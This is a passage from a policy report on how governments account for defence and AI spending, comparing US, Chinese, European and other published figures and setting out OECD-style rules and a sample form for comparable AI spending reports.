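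| Main use of the figures | Reassuring a neighbour | Showing openness across the region | Following plans and budgets | Judging whether members pay their share |

Being only two states clearly helped Argentina and Chile, which could decide how to account for a single agency by discussing it. But the number of states can't be the main explanation, because NATO has 32 members and a better definition than the twelve-member register seems to have had. NATO also has permanent staff and decades of practice, and it uses the results for a purpose that matters to heads of government.

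The groups that did the most work on definitions were those whose members wanted to compare totals with each other. A formal obligation seems to matter less. The OSCE has the most explicit reporting duty, yet Russia abandoned it and faced only criticism. Outside technical help was valuable in Argentina and Chile because it meant neither government had to accept the other's accounting, but it was not enough to make the Chilean-Peruvian exercise succeed.

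### Whether any of this reduced tension

The evidence is weak in all four cases. Argentina and Chile are usually cited as the best example, and Silva, writing on the South American register, counts their mechanism among the region's successful ones. The two countries stayed on good terms, but their relations had improved before ECLAC began work, and that improvement was a major reason the exercise was possible. UNASUR's register appeared when war between its members was already unlikely, and nobody can say what would have happened without the register.

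The OSCE's record is less encouraging. Russia belonged to the exchange when it fought Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine in 2022. The exchange did not prevent war, though one could argue that relations would have been worse without it. We can learn little from NATO's figures about tension between rivals, since its members are allies and have used the figures to press one another to spend more.

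Chile's defence white paper provides the most direct evidence that published figures influence military planning. *Libro de la Defensa Nacional de Chile* treats other states' published defence spending as an economic measure of the threat they pose, after correcting for exchange rates and local costs such as pay. It warns that misjudging a threat can push up spending and start an arms race. Chilean planners therefore at least claimed to use the kind of figures that ECLAC had made comparable. The white paper attributes Chile's fairly steady spending, at about 1.8 per cent of GDP, partly to a reduced sense of threat, but does not attribute that reduction to the exchange with Argentina.

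## What governments now publish about their AI spending

Few government budgets contain an AI heading, and no group of states has agreed on what should go under one. Argentina and Chile could argue over individual police forces and pension funds because each began with a published defence budget, but most governments have no such starting point for AI. The United States publishes the most detailed yearly figures, but they cover only research. For most other countries, readers have to rely on multi-year announcements and outside estimates.

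### American research budgets

The American figures come from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across the federal government. In its latest supplement to the president's budget, NITRD (2026) lists AI research at about twenty agencies, including the Pentagon's laboratories.

Each agency assigns each of its computing research programmes to just one of twelve areas, including AI. It then estimates how much of its spending in the other eleven areas also advances AI. NITRD calls the spending in the AI area "core AI" and the estimated amount from the other areas "AI crosscut". A hospital data project that uses machine learning would probably count towards the crosscut.

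| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI in other areas | Total | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,237 million dollars | 1,674 million | 3,911 million | Final budget authority |
| 2025 | 2,357 million dollars | 1,834 million | 4,191 million | Estimate based on enacted appropriations |
| 2026 | 1,834 million dollars | 989 million | 2,823 million | President's request |

None of these figures is an outlay. NITRD labels the 2024 column "actual", but a footnote defines that as budget authority, the amount that agencies may legally commit. The UN's form asks for outlays, so a government that copied the "actual" column onto an AI form modelled on it would report the wrong figure.

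The last row is also out of date, because the supplement appeared in May 2026, seven months into the fiscal year, but gave the request that the president had sent to Congress a year earlier. NITRD attributes the drop of a third partly to a search for savings and partly to agencies tending to spend more than they request in high-priority fields, so the table does not show that American AI research fell by that much. The Congressional Research Service put all federal research in the 2026 request at 181.4 billion dollars, of which AI accounted for about 1.6 per cent.

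Published spending figures can differ from stated policy. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the 2026 request called for maintaining the National Science Foundation's (NSF) current AI funding. In the NITRD tables, the NSF's core AI research falls from 549 million dollars in 2025 to 412 million in the 2026 request, a cut of 25 per cent. With the AI share of its other research included, the cut is 42 per cent. The budget office and the foundation may have counted different programmes as AI, but the tables don't include the information needed to reconcile the two.

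### How agencies decide what counts

The agencies appear to use different rules for the crosscut. In 2024 the NSF counted half of its spending on robotics and autonomous systems as AI research. The Pentagon spent 347 million dollars in the same area and counted 2.8 million, less than 1 per cent. It may report its AI-heavy robotics as core AI, which would leave little to count under robotics. But if it had counted half, as the NSF did, its AI total would have been about 170 million dollars higher for the same research.

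The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, supplied almost a third of the 2024 total. In its crosscut figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026, it counted 40.3 per cent of its large-scale data research and 24.3 per cent of its spending on advanced computing facilities as AI each year. A project-by-project count would be unlikely to give the same percentages every year, so the NIH probably applies fixed shares to its budget. If so, the figures would not reflect a change in how much of its research involves AI until someone revised the shares.

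Computing and chips mostly fall outside the AI total. The Energy Department spent 755 million dollars on advanced computing facilities and applications in 2024 and counted 51 million of that as AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, planned about a billion dollars of electronics research for 2026 and reported no AI share. Both choices are defensible, since supercomputers also run climate models and better chips have many uses, but they make the figures least informative about the equipment that large AI systems need most.

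The Pentagon and DARPA accounted for 806 million dollars of the 2024 total, or about 21 per cent. The remaining 3.1 billion dollars is the nearest thing to an official figure for civilian AI research, although it includes 60 million for the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm both belong to the NITRD subcommittee, but the supplement does not list their budgets.

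### What the Pentagon can count

Besides research, militaries spend money on buying and operating AI systems. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2024) gave a broader figure of 1.8 billion dollars for AI in that year's defence budget, and described it as money the Pentagon had received. The figure was almost certainly a request, because the article appeared on 6 March 2024, more than two weeks before Congress finished the year's defence appropriations. It is more than twice the defence research spending that NITRD records for the same fiscal year.

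The Pentagon also uses the label "autonomy". Its request for fiscal year 2026 listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at 13.4 billion dollars, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. That money buys airframes, engines and radios as well as software. Depending on the official label used, a foreign analyst could put American military AI spending at under one billion dollars, about two billion or more than 13 billion. The categories probably overlap, so the analyst could not safely add them together.

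Auditors have doubted for years that the Pentagon knows how much it spends on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the Pentagon's AI strategies did not fully describe the resources they would need. Congress had by then ordered an inventory of the Pentagon's AI projects. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) explains that the inventory left out classified projects and everything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, because the department could not yet track AI spending at that level of detail. Officials expected to find more projects once they could examine those accounts, but could not estimate how many.

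Operations accounts typically pay for software subscriptions, cloud computing and support once a system is in use. An inventory that omits them will lean towards research, and GAO found that the portfolio appeared to lean that way. The share of spending that such an inventory misses should grow as the forces move from testing AI to using it.

The problem remained in 2026. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on another GAO audit, said the Pentagon's research office estimated that it knew of only 70 to 80 per cent of what the armed services were developing in fields including AI. The estimate concerns projects and cannot be converted directly into dollars, but an office unaware of a fifth or more of the work can hardly report what it costs. The newspaper put AI funding at more than $1 billion in 2025, while the NITRD tables list $855 million for defence AI research in that fiscal year.

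Governments publish even less about AI spending by intelligence agencies. The American government discloses the total of its national intelligence budget each year but keeps the breakdown secret, so the public cannot separate AI spending from spending on satellites and staff.

### What outsiders can see in China

The Chinese government publishes spending totals for defence and for science, but not for AI. Outsiders can see parts of several kinds of AI spending. Central bodies award research grants through competitions and publish some of the results. State-backed investment funds announce their capital, and a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan to invest over several years. Cities including Shanghai subsidise computing time for local companies. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its contracts.

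In December 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to estimate a national total from such fragments. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) estimated that China's public investment in AI research was "on the order of a few billion dollars" in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had low to moderate confidence in this estimate, but were more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year.

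The estimate was much lower than some earlier claims. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* cites a speaker at a US Air Force event who put Chinese spending at 12 billion dollars and predicted it would reach at least 70 billion by 2020.

CSET began with the finance ministry's record of national research spending. According to MIT Technology Review, the researchers then compared it with funding calls and abstracts of funded projects to set upper and lower bounds on AI's share. The civilian estimate relied on public data from two large programmes, the National Natural Science Foundation and the national key research programme, according to a Chinese-language summary by CSET. The defence estimate was cruder because it used finance ministry spending with no named purpose, at least some of which the researchers believed to be military.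 They left out state investment funds because they did not regard the funds' spending as research and thought officials might exaggerate the funds' size.

The Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre that advises the White House, later counted AI research in the same grant programmes again and found 138 million dollars, compared with CSET's estimate of between 211 and 452 million. They disagreed most about one programme, in which the institute classed 0.7 per cent of the money it examined as AI and CSET classed between 3 and 13 per cent. CSET had also counted all 131 million dollars of a set of large national projects, while the institute counted 82 million.

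These were the most open Chinese programmes, yet two competent teams' counts still differed by a factor of between 1.5 and 3.3. Even CSET's higher count came to less than half a billion dollars, so most of its "few billion" must have come from applying a rough AI share to spending that outsiders could not examine project by project. The institute concluded that outsiders could not credibly estimate China's wider civilian spending on AI research. That seems right for a precise total, but it does not undermine CSET's weaker claim that the total was not tens of billions.

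CSET got a different picture of military spending from a later study of more than 18,300 public contracts awarded by the PLA and state-owned defence companies. The study, reported by the South China Morning Post, concluded that the Chinese military might be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. Published contracts give only a partial view of what a PLA unit buys, because it can keep sensitive purchases off the public list.

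The largest figure is for investment funds. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts their investment in AI firms at an estimated 184 billion dollars between 2000 and 2023. The report cites this as a reason to think that private investment figures understate China's total. Spread evenly, the investment would come to 7.7 billion a year. But most of these funds date from the 2010s, and if they invested nearly all the money in the last ten years of that period, the average would be about 18 billion. The Science & Technology Policy Institute thought they could have invested at most 6 billion in 2018.

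Either way, the state received shares in return for the money, and the companies may have spent much of it on factories or sales. Adding these investments to research grants would produce a large total with no clear meaning.

CSET's estimate is eight years out of date. It covers China's spending before large language models became a government priority, so it is not a valid measure of what China spends in 2026.

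### Announcements and yearly budgets elsewhere

Governments outside the United States and China usually publicise the size of a programme, and the annual budget can look very different.

The gap is widest in the European Union. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, including 20 billion for very large computing centres that it calls gigafactories. Private investors were to provide three-quarters of the 200 billion. The Commission usually puts its own AI spending through its research and digital programmes at about 1 billion euros a year. Member states also fund AI from national budgets, and some contribute to the same computing centres, so a European total would have to avoid counting joint projects twice.

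India shows how slowly an announced sum can turn into spending. In March 2024 the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees for a five-year national AI mission, an average of about 21 billion a year. The first budget allotted 5.5 billion, which the government later revised down to 1.7 billion. For 2025–26 it budgeted 20 billion. The largest of these official figures for the programme is about 60 times the smallest.

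Governments can also drop spending they have announced. In August 2024 a new British government shelved 1.3 billion pounds of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying no money had been set aside for them. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to 750 million pounds, and its spending review that month also promised 2 billion pounds for AI over several years. A total of every British announcement since 2023 would count the Edinburgh supercomputer twice.

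South Korea comes closest to publishing a yearly total for AI spending across government. In August 2025 it proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, about three times the 3.3 trillion it had budgeted for 2025. The sum covers computing, research, training and the adoption of AI in industry and public services. Because the request is for a single year, it is much easier to use than a multi-year pledge. But the tripling probably reflects some relabelling as well as new money, because a factory automation grant attracts more support in such a budget if a ministry calls it AI.

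### Estimating from grants and contracts

When a government does not publish a total, researchers can build one in two ways. They can add up the budget lines that officials have labelled as AI, as a reader of the NITRD tables does, and accept the officials' judgement of what counts as AI. Or they can collect the texts of grants and contracts and decide for themselves which concern AI. The second method applies one rule to every agency and can reveal spending that no budget line identifies, but it depends on short descriptions that officials wrote for other purposes.

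The simplest way to identify AI spending is a keyword search. For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected new US federal contracts whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

| Period | Contracts | Money obligated | Potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | 261 million dollars | 355 million dollars |
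| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | 675 million dollars | 4.6 billion dollars |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | 7.2 billion dollars | 91.8 billion dollars |

An obligation is money the government has committed to pay. The potential value is the most it could pay if it used every option in the contract. In the latest period, the potential value was almost 13 times the obligations, so the 91.8 billion dollars should not be read as spending. Denford and colleagues nevertheless use potential value to conclude that the Pentagon accounts for 98.9 per cent of federal AI spending. Its share of the number of contracts was 76 per cent.

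The periods also differ in length. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966 per cent from the second period to the third, but the third lasted about ten months longer. The monthly rate still rose roughly sevenfold. They also give 489 contracts for the whole government in the second period but 657 for the Defense Department alone, so either one number is wrong or the two count different things.

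A keyword search both undercounts and overcounts AI spending. It misses a contract for a self-piloting drone if the description never uses the term, and it counts the full value of a billion-dollar software contract that mentions AI once. AI is also fashionable, so companies and officials now have good reason to write "AI" in descriptions that would have said "analytics" in 2018.

Stanford HAI uses a more careful method for the United States. It tracks individual payments committed under grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals that avoid the usual purchasing rules. It counts an award only from when AI work first appears in it. If an agency amends a ten-year computing contract in year six to add machine learning, the first five years stay out of the total, but everything committed afterwards still seems to count, including ordinary computing work. Stanford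 HAI does not explain in its chapter on public investment how it decides whether an award concerns AI.

By this method, American agencies committed 5.86 billion dollars in 2024, including 5.05 billion in grants. The total for 2013 to 2024 was 20.4 billion.

For Europe, Stanford HAI had to use weaker data. It found 3.7 billion dollars of AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including 1.6 billion in Britain, 505 million in Germany and 320 million in France. Many of these are umbrella agreements that state only a maximum value, and often nobody publishes what the buyer actually spent. The European figures also exclude grants, which made up 86 per cent of the American total in 2024.

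Stanford HAI reports 454 million dollars of British AI contracts in 2024 and 810 million that American agencies committed through contracts and similar agreements. It presents the figures separately because the British one includes contract ceilings, the maximum that could be spent, while the American one counts commitments. The two therefore can't be used to work out how much Britain spends relative to the United States.

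The newest approach uses a language model to identify AI contracts. For the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* dataset, GPT-5 classified 6.1 million contracts from many countries, and the published data contain 17,865 it labelled as AI-related. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has done similar work on research grants by analysing the titles and abstracts of funded projects.

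A model can recognise AI work that a keyword search would miss. But AI contracts make up only about 0.3 per cent of the World Bank's collection, so even a very accurate model can produce a list with many mistakes. If the model were right about 99.9 per cent of the contracts that have nothing to do with AI, it would still wrongly label about 6,000 of them as AI contracts, a third of the published dataset. The actual error rate may be lower, but someone has to check a sample of the positive results by hand before the totals mean much.

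### Two totals for the United States

The American figures for 2024 are a good test of these methods because the government's count, from NITRD, and an outside one, from Stanford HAI, cover nearly the same period. Stanford HAI's total is 50 per cent higher. The table shows the difference by agency, calculated from the shares and budgets that the two sources give.

| Agency | Stanford HAI, 2024 | NITRD, fiscal year 2024 |
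|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 2.13 billion dollars | 1.50 billion dollars |
| National Science Foundation | 1.90 billion dollars | 0.82 billion dollars |
| Defense | 0.71 billion dollars | 0.81 billion dollars |
| Energy | 0.31 billion dollars | 0.47 billion dollars |
| Commerce | 0.27 billion dollars | 0.07 billion dollars |
| Agriculture | 0.17 billion dollars | 0.11 billion dollars |
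| Others | 0.37 billion dollars | 0.13 billion dollars |
| Total | 5.86 billion dollars | 3.91 billion dollars |

More than half of the gap comes from the NSF, and most of the rest comes from the health department. Both agencies mainly give grants to universities. A difference between calendar and fiscal years could shift some awards from one year to the next, but could not plausibly double the NSF's figure.

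The two counts probably differ because they treat mixed projects differently. Suppose the NSF gives a biologist a million dollars to study proteins, partly with machine learning. Under the NITRD system, officials can count part of the grant as AI, or none of it if they do not regard it as computing research. A text classifier would tend to count the full million. The 1.90 billion dollars that Stanford HAI attributes to the NSF equals 94 per cent of what the foundation reported across all twelve areas of computing research. The NSF's own figures show that AI made up a smaller share of that research, so the Stanford HAI count probably includes many grants from other fields.

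The outside count is too low for the Energy Department. Much of the department's research takes place in national laboratories, which contractors run under very large general agreements. A search for AI in grant and contract descriptions would therefore find little trace of the laboratories' AI projects, but the department's own budget staff can identify them.

The two defence totals are close, but this may be a coincidence. NITRD counts only research, while Stanford HAI includes purchases, so the NITRD total probably omits some spending that the Stanford HAI total contains.

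The NITRD total is the better measure of money spent on developing AI, because the people who divided up the mixed projects knew what was in them. The outside total may better show how far AI has spread through publicly funded science. Neither is wrong, but a foreign government that saw only one of them could misjudge US spending by 2 billion dollars, even though the United States is the most transparent of the large spenders.

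Two outside counts can disagree even when both use American contracts. Denford and colleagues found 0.9 billion dollars of obligations up to September 2023, while Stanford HAI found about 3.8 billion in contracts and similar agreements for 2013 to 2023, only a small part from before 2016. For later years, Denford and colleagues have the higher figure, averaging almost 3 billion dollars a year in their latest period, compared with Stanford HAI's 0.8 billion for 2024. Rapid growth in 2025 and early 2026 may explain part of this reversal, as may a few very large contracts that only one count included.

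### No figure for frontier AI

None of these governments publishes a separate total for frontier AI. The American category is far too broad to serve as one. In 2024 the Agriculture Department reported 102 million dollars of core AI research to NITRD, more than the 60 million reported by the nuclear weapons agency. Hardly any of the farm research would have involved systems near the limit of current capability. The NITRD tables also do not separate the training of large models from other AI research.

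Computing budgets offer a better clue, because advanced models need so much computing power. India has published a breakdown of its AI mission, with 44 per cent of the five-year budget going to computing capacity. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports a US request of 1.2 billion dollars for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories in fiscal year 2027. That is nearly four times what the Energy Department had requested for core AI research the year before.

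A budget for a computer does not show how the computer will be used. Scientists at Oak Ridge could train a large model or simulate a fusion reactor on the same machine, and the budget line would not change.

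## How an AI spending report could be made comparable

Even if countries agreed on which programmes count as frontier AI, two governments could honestly report very different sums for identical work. One might buy its computers while the other rents them, or one might give grants while the other cuts taxes. An AI spending report would need rules for these cases.

Governments already follow such rules when they compile research statistics. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* is the standard international guide, with a chapter on measuring research and development from government budgets. Officials look for every budget item that may support research and estimate what share of each item does. Many of these rules would suit an AI report, but they leave out several things that a state AI programme pays for.

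### Counting each payment once

To find out what research cost, statisticians can ask either its funders or the laboratories, universities and companies that perform it. The OECD generally prefers to ask the performers because they know what they spent. But their answers take time to collect, and they may not know which government policy the money served, so the OECD recommends asking funders for figures on government budgets.

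Funders are also the better source for an AI spending report, because the report is meant to show what the state pays for. A company working under contract may have commercial reasons to keep its costs private. Using funders' figures affects the totals, because the OECD counts the full price of a research contract, including the contractor's profit. A government that pays a company 120 million dollars for work costing 100 million would report 120 million, but it would report 100 million if it did the same work in its own laboratory.

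If every public body reported its own payments, adding them up would count some money more than once. Suppose a science ministry gives 50 million dollars to a funding agency, which passes 40 million to a university, which pays 10 million to a national computing centre. The payments add up to 100 million, but the state has spent only 50 million. Officials can avoid this by counting money when it leaves the central budget and ignoring later transfers between public bodies.

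Australia made a similar correction in its military return for 2023, which the United Nations published the following year. It counted the military pensions it paid but left out the defence department's notional contributions towards them, which came to 1.15 billion Australian dollars. Including both would have raised the declared total by 2 per cent.

Public bodies also earn money. In the OECD's example, a research institute has a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million comes from outside clients, so officials count only the other 7 million. A state computing centre that sold time to companies would subtract the fees in the same way. The net figure correctly measures the state's contribution but understates the centre's size.

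### AI inside larger projects

Much AI spending is part of something else, such as a hospital data system or a new aircraft. For mixed items, the OECD advises officials to estimate the share that is research and to publish the shares they use. Suppose a government spends 200 million dollars on a hospital data system, decides that 15 per cent of it is AI, and reports 30 million. If a new official puts the share at 30 per cent, reported AI spending doubles even though the system hasn't changed. A foreign reader who can see the shares will notice this, and can apply a different share if the official one seems wrong. American agencies already estimate AI shares for their computing research, apparently by different rules.

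The alternative is to assign each project to its main purpose. The OECD does this when it divides research budgets among 14 objectives, such as health, energy and defence. If a defence ministry pays to develop fuel cells for soldiers in remote places, the money counts as defence, even though the research concerns energy. This rule is simple, but AI is a technique used for many purposes and has no heading among the 14. Existing research budget statistics therefore can't give an AI total, and officials would have to go through the budget again to produce one.

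Using main purpose to decide what counts as AI would also mean that a project that was 51 per cent AI counted in full, while one that was 49 per cent AI did not count at all. That may be acceptable for thousands of small grants, where the errors could partly cancel out and estimating each grant's AI share would not be worth the effort, but states would need to estimate the AI share of large projects.

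The most expensive mixed item will often be a computing centre that serves AI researchers, climate scientists and engineers. Its operators normally log which jobs run on the machine, so they could allocate the cost to AI in proportion to the machine time AI jobs used. They would know that proportion only after the year ended.

### Budgeted or paid

The OECD describes seven stages in a government budget, from early forecasts to final payment. It lets countries choose which stage to measure, as long as they are consistent. However, it suggests using the first budget that parliament passes for preliminary figures and the final appropriations for definitive ones, and advises against using the amounts the government later commits or pays. The UN's military report, by contrast, asks for outlays.

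The difference between budgeted amounts and outlays matters most for programmes that last several years. The OECD's rule assigns money to the year in which the government budgets it, regardless of when the work takes place. If a parliament votes 5 billion dollars for a five-year AI programme in a single budget, the whole sum appears in the first year and nothing in the next four. Outlays would more closely reflect what happened each year, especially where programmes start late.

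An AI spending report should probably ask governments for actual outlays but accept budgeted figures from those that don't have outlays by the deadline. The form should include a box to show which they used.

### Loans, shares and tax credits

A government can support AI without paying for it directly. The OECD has rules for most forms of indirect support, but some of those rules would hide spending that other governments care about.

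| Method of support | OECD rule for research budgets | Possible rule for an AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or contract | Count in full | Count in full |
| Loan | Count only what the government expects to lose | Same, with the full loan shown separately |
| Shares in a company | Leave out | Show separately |
| Tax credit | Leave out | Show an estimate separately |
| State-owned company's own money | Leave out | Show separately if the government ordered the work |
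| Local government spending | Count if significant and available | Count if significant |
| Support with no reliable cash value | Leave out | Describe in the remarks |

The OECD leaves out share purchases because the government receives an asset in return. This is reasonable accounting, but a company that sells the state a billion dollars of shares can spend the money on chips, just as it could with a grant. A government could therefore make its AI programme look smaller by replacing grants with share purchases. Adding the purchases to the total could overstate AI spending, because the company may spend the money on offices or marketing. Showing them on a separate line lets readers decide whether to count them.

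The reported figure for a loan depends on how much officials expect to recover. If a government lends an AI company 100 million dollars and expects to recover 95 million, it counts 5 million as spending. A government that expected to recover only 60 million would count 40 million for the same loan. The OECD also keeps later debt forgiveness out of the research budget total. A government could therefore lend 100 million, declare that it expected full repayment, cancel the debt two years later and never include any of it in the total.

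Tax credits are harder to measure because the money never leaves the treasury. The government learns the cost when companies file their tax returns, which may be more than a year later. A company can also claim for all its research without saying how much concerned AI. The OECD recommends leaving tax relief out of budget figures when countries report internationally, and covers it in a separate chapter. A government that regards the relief as part of its budget should list it separately so that nobody counts it twice.

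### State companies and local governments

The OECD leaves out research that state-owned companies pay for themselves, because the companies raise the money in the market. Some of these companies behave much like private ones, but others follow government instructions. A government could tell a state telephone company to build an AI computing centre out of the company's profits, and the spending would not appear in the research budget.

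The International Energy Agency (IEA), which belongs to the OECD, faced this problem in energy research and chose a wider definition. Its series includes state-owned companies and demonstration projects, in which engineers build and run a prototype at or near commercial scale. It counts these projects because they are often an important part of developing a technology and can be too risky for private companies to fund alone. The IEA lists demonstration projects separately, so readers can still compare research alone.

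The IEA's series is a good model for AI because it covers one technology more fully without forcing countries to change their general research statistics. An AI series would need a narrower rule on state companies, such as counting only work that the government ordered, to avoid including spending on something like a state bank's chatbot.

Local governments may matter too. To save work, the OECD lets countries omit them if their contribution is small or the data are unavailable. The exception for unavailable data would be too generous for AI in a country like China, where cities subsidise computing time for local companies.

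### Computing that the state buys, rents or gives away

When a government buys research equipment, the OECD counts the full price in the budget that funds the purchase. It then adds running costs each year, minus any fees from users. It recommends leaving out depreciation, the equipment's yearly loss in value, because including it would count the equipment twice. New Zealand follows a similar practice in its military return and says so in its remarks.

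The OECD says large purchases can distort comparisons and asks governments to list them separately if possible. Rented computing doesn't cause this distortion, because the government pays as it uses the service. The UN military form does little to separate purchases from rentals. The older version that Belarus uses has a line for rent, which Belarus left blank for 2024, but the current standardized form has no such line. The OECD makes a similar distinction for software, classing a licence that lasts a year or less as current spending.

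Governments can also provide land, electricity or computing time free or below cost. For research facilities, the OECD measures the subsidy as the difference between what a service costs to provide and what the user pays. If a state power company charges a data centre 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity that costs 8 cents to supply, and the data centre draws 100 megawatts all year, the subsidy is about 44 million dollars a year. But the cost of supply is debatable, particularly where the state owns the power stations and sets the price of fuel. Governments could instead report quantities, such as megawatt-hours and hectares, in their remarks and leave readers to value them.

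Free computing time on a public machine needs no extra entry. The government has already counted the machine and its electricity, so adding the value of the time it gave away would count them twice.

### Buying and running AI

The largest gap in research statistics is spending on AI that governments use. Under the OECD's manual, an activity counts as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A ministry's purchase of chatbot subscriptions for 100,000 civil servants does not qualify, and neither does an army's daily use of a finished model on satellite images, however much computing this takes.

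The OECD also leaves out goods and services that merely incorporate research, unless the budget identifies the research part and the government pays for it specifically. A state could therefore pay a company 500 million dollars for access to an advanced model and record no research spending, even if most of the price went toward recovering the company's training costs.

Using research statistics alone would therefore make a programme look smaller as it matured. A government might spend 200 million dollars a year developing a military planning system, then cut research to 50 million and spend 600 million a year running it. Its research spending would fall by three-quarters while its total spending on the system more than tripled. An AI spending report has to include purchases and running costs, but this makes the initial list of programmes more important, because without a strict list governments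 would count ordinary office software that has an AI feature.

### Three states doing the same work

Honest returns can differ widely for the same work, as a hypothetical example shows. State A buys 300 million dollars of chips that will last four years and pays its staff 100 million a year. State B rents the same amount of computing for 75 million a year and pays equally skilled staff 30 million, because local wages are lower. State C has no programme of its own but gives tax credits to a company that does the same work.

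| Millions of dollars, first year | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 300 | 75 | |
| Staff | 100 | 30 | |
| Reported total | 400 | 105 | 0 |
| Computing, with A's purchase spread over four years | 75 | 75 | |
| Staff, at A's wages | 100 | 100 | |
| Adjusted total | 175 | 175 | Depends on the rule for tax credits |

State A appears to spend almost four times as much as State B. The following year, A has no chips to buy and reports 100 million, while B reports 105 million. Although neither government has changed what it is doing, a reader might conclude that A had abandoned most of its programme.

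Applying the OECD's rules would not help much, because all three states would still report 400, 105 and 0. The OECD counts A's purchase in full, leaves B's wages as they are and excludes C's tax credits. But it also asks governments to list capital spending separately, which is useful because a reader can then spread A's purchase over several years.

State C's figure depends on how much of the company's spending its tax credits repay. Suppose the company also spends 175 million dollars a year. If the credits repaid all of it, C would give up 175 million in tax, and its support would match the adjusted spending of A and B. If they repaid a fifth, C would give up 35 million and the company would pay the other 140 million. Reporting 35 million would be correct, although the same work was going on in all three countries, because a report on state spending can't measure AI work that private investors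 pay for.

Even the match between A and B depends on convenient assumptions. In practice, rent covers electricity, buildings, maintenance and the owner's profit, while A would pay for most of these separately. A's adjusted total also depends on how long the chips last. It would be 200 million if they last three years and 150 million if they last six. Governments could agree on one chip lifetime, which seems safer than asking each for its own estimate, since almost none supplied such figures in the 1980 trial of the military form.

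### Why chips and wages need different conversions

Advanced chips sell internationally at prices that don't vary much with local wages, so 75 million dollars buys State B about as much computing as it would buy State A. The market exchange rate is therefore the right one for that part of B's budget. It is the wrong one for salaries, because B can hire for 30 million dollars staff who would cost A 100 million.

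Converting the whole budget at a single rate can make B's programme look too small or too large. At the market rate, it comes to 105 million dollars, which is too low. Multiplying the whole budget by the ratio between the two countries' wages gives 350 million, twice the correct figure. As with a military budget, each type of cost needs its own purchasing-power parity, so the report would need at least one line for staff and another for computing.

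Export controls can force some countries to pay more for chips or use weaker ones, so the world price may not apply to those countries. The best AI researchers can move abroad, so their pay may be closer to international levels than the pay of technicians who run the machines. A purchasing power parity based on average wages would then overstate how many leading researchers a poorer country could afford.

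### Why computing prices complicate trends

Comparisons over time are harder, because the price of computing can change much faster than prices in general. If that price fell by 30 per cent a year, a government that spent 75 million dollars every year could buy nearly three times as much computing after three years. An analyst who adjusted the budget for general inflation of 3 per cent a year would report that it had shrunk by more than 8 per cent.

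Falling prices would also stop the figures for States A and B from matching. By the fourth year, B would be renting the same computing for about 26 million dollars, while A's accounts would still show 75 million for chips it had bought at the old price. With staff valued at A's wages, A's total would be 175 million and B's would be 126 million for identical work. An analyst could correct this by valuing A's chips at the current rental price, if someone published a reliable one.

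A price index for computing would need a fixed unit to measure, and no unit is an obvious choice. Suppose a new chip costs twice as much as the old one, trains models three times as fast, but runs finished models only one and a half times as fast. The price of computing has fallen by a third for training and risen by a third for running models. Statisticians face a similar problem with each new fighter aircraft, but they have more time to work on it because air forces keep the same model for decades. Shortages can also raise chip prices, so assuming that prices fall steadily would not be a reliable substitute for an index.

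For these reasons, governments should report what they paid and leave price adjustments to analysts. It would help if they also gave the year they bought their main equipment.

### Classified programmes

A government can include secret AI spending in its total without describing the work. But if it publishes an open AI budget of 500 million dollars and reports a total of 800 million, anyone can work out that secret programmes cost about 300 million. Some governments might accept this, as the United States does when it publishes its total intelligence budget, but others would leave secret spending out of the total.

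A government that leaves secret AI spending out of its report does less harm if it says so. A yes-or-no box on the form would let it tell other states that the total is incomplete without revealing the missing amount. A government might still refuse to tick the box, since that would confirm that secret work existed. It could also give a false answer, and nobody could prove this from the form. The box would mainly help honest governments avoid misleading others by accident.

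### What a short form might look like

The form below is only an illustration, with invented figures in millions of crowns. No government or UN body has proposed it.

| Type of cost | Amount paid | Funding route | Classified spending left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 120 | State laboratories | Yes |
| Computing equipment and buildings bought | 300 | State laboratories | No |
| Computing and AI services rented | 60 | Contracts | No |
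| Electricity and other running costs | 40 | State laboratories | No |
| Research by outside bodies | 80 | Grants | No |
| **Total** | **600** | | **Yes** |
| Not in the total | 90 | Shares 50, tax credits 40 | No |

States would use a short remarks box to record the months covered, whether the figures are planned or actual, the share of each mixed project counted as AI spending, and any land or power provided free.

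The layout resembles the UN's simplified military form but omits the general research row. Much of a frontier AI programme is research, so if the row were included, a scientist's salary could go under either staff or research, and governments in the 1980 trial chose differently.

The row for outside research is the weakest part. It does not divide grants between salaries and computing, so analysts can't convert them properly, and a state that worked mainly through universities would disclose little. The government could ask large recipients for a rough split and leave small grants undivided.

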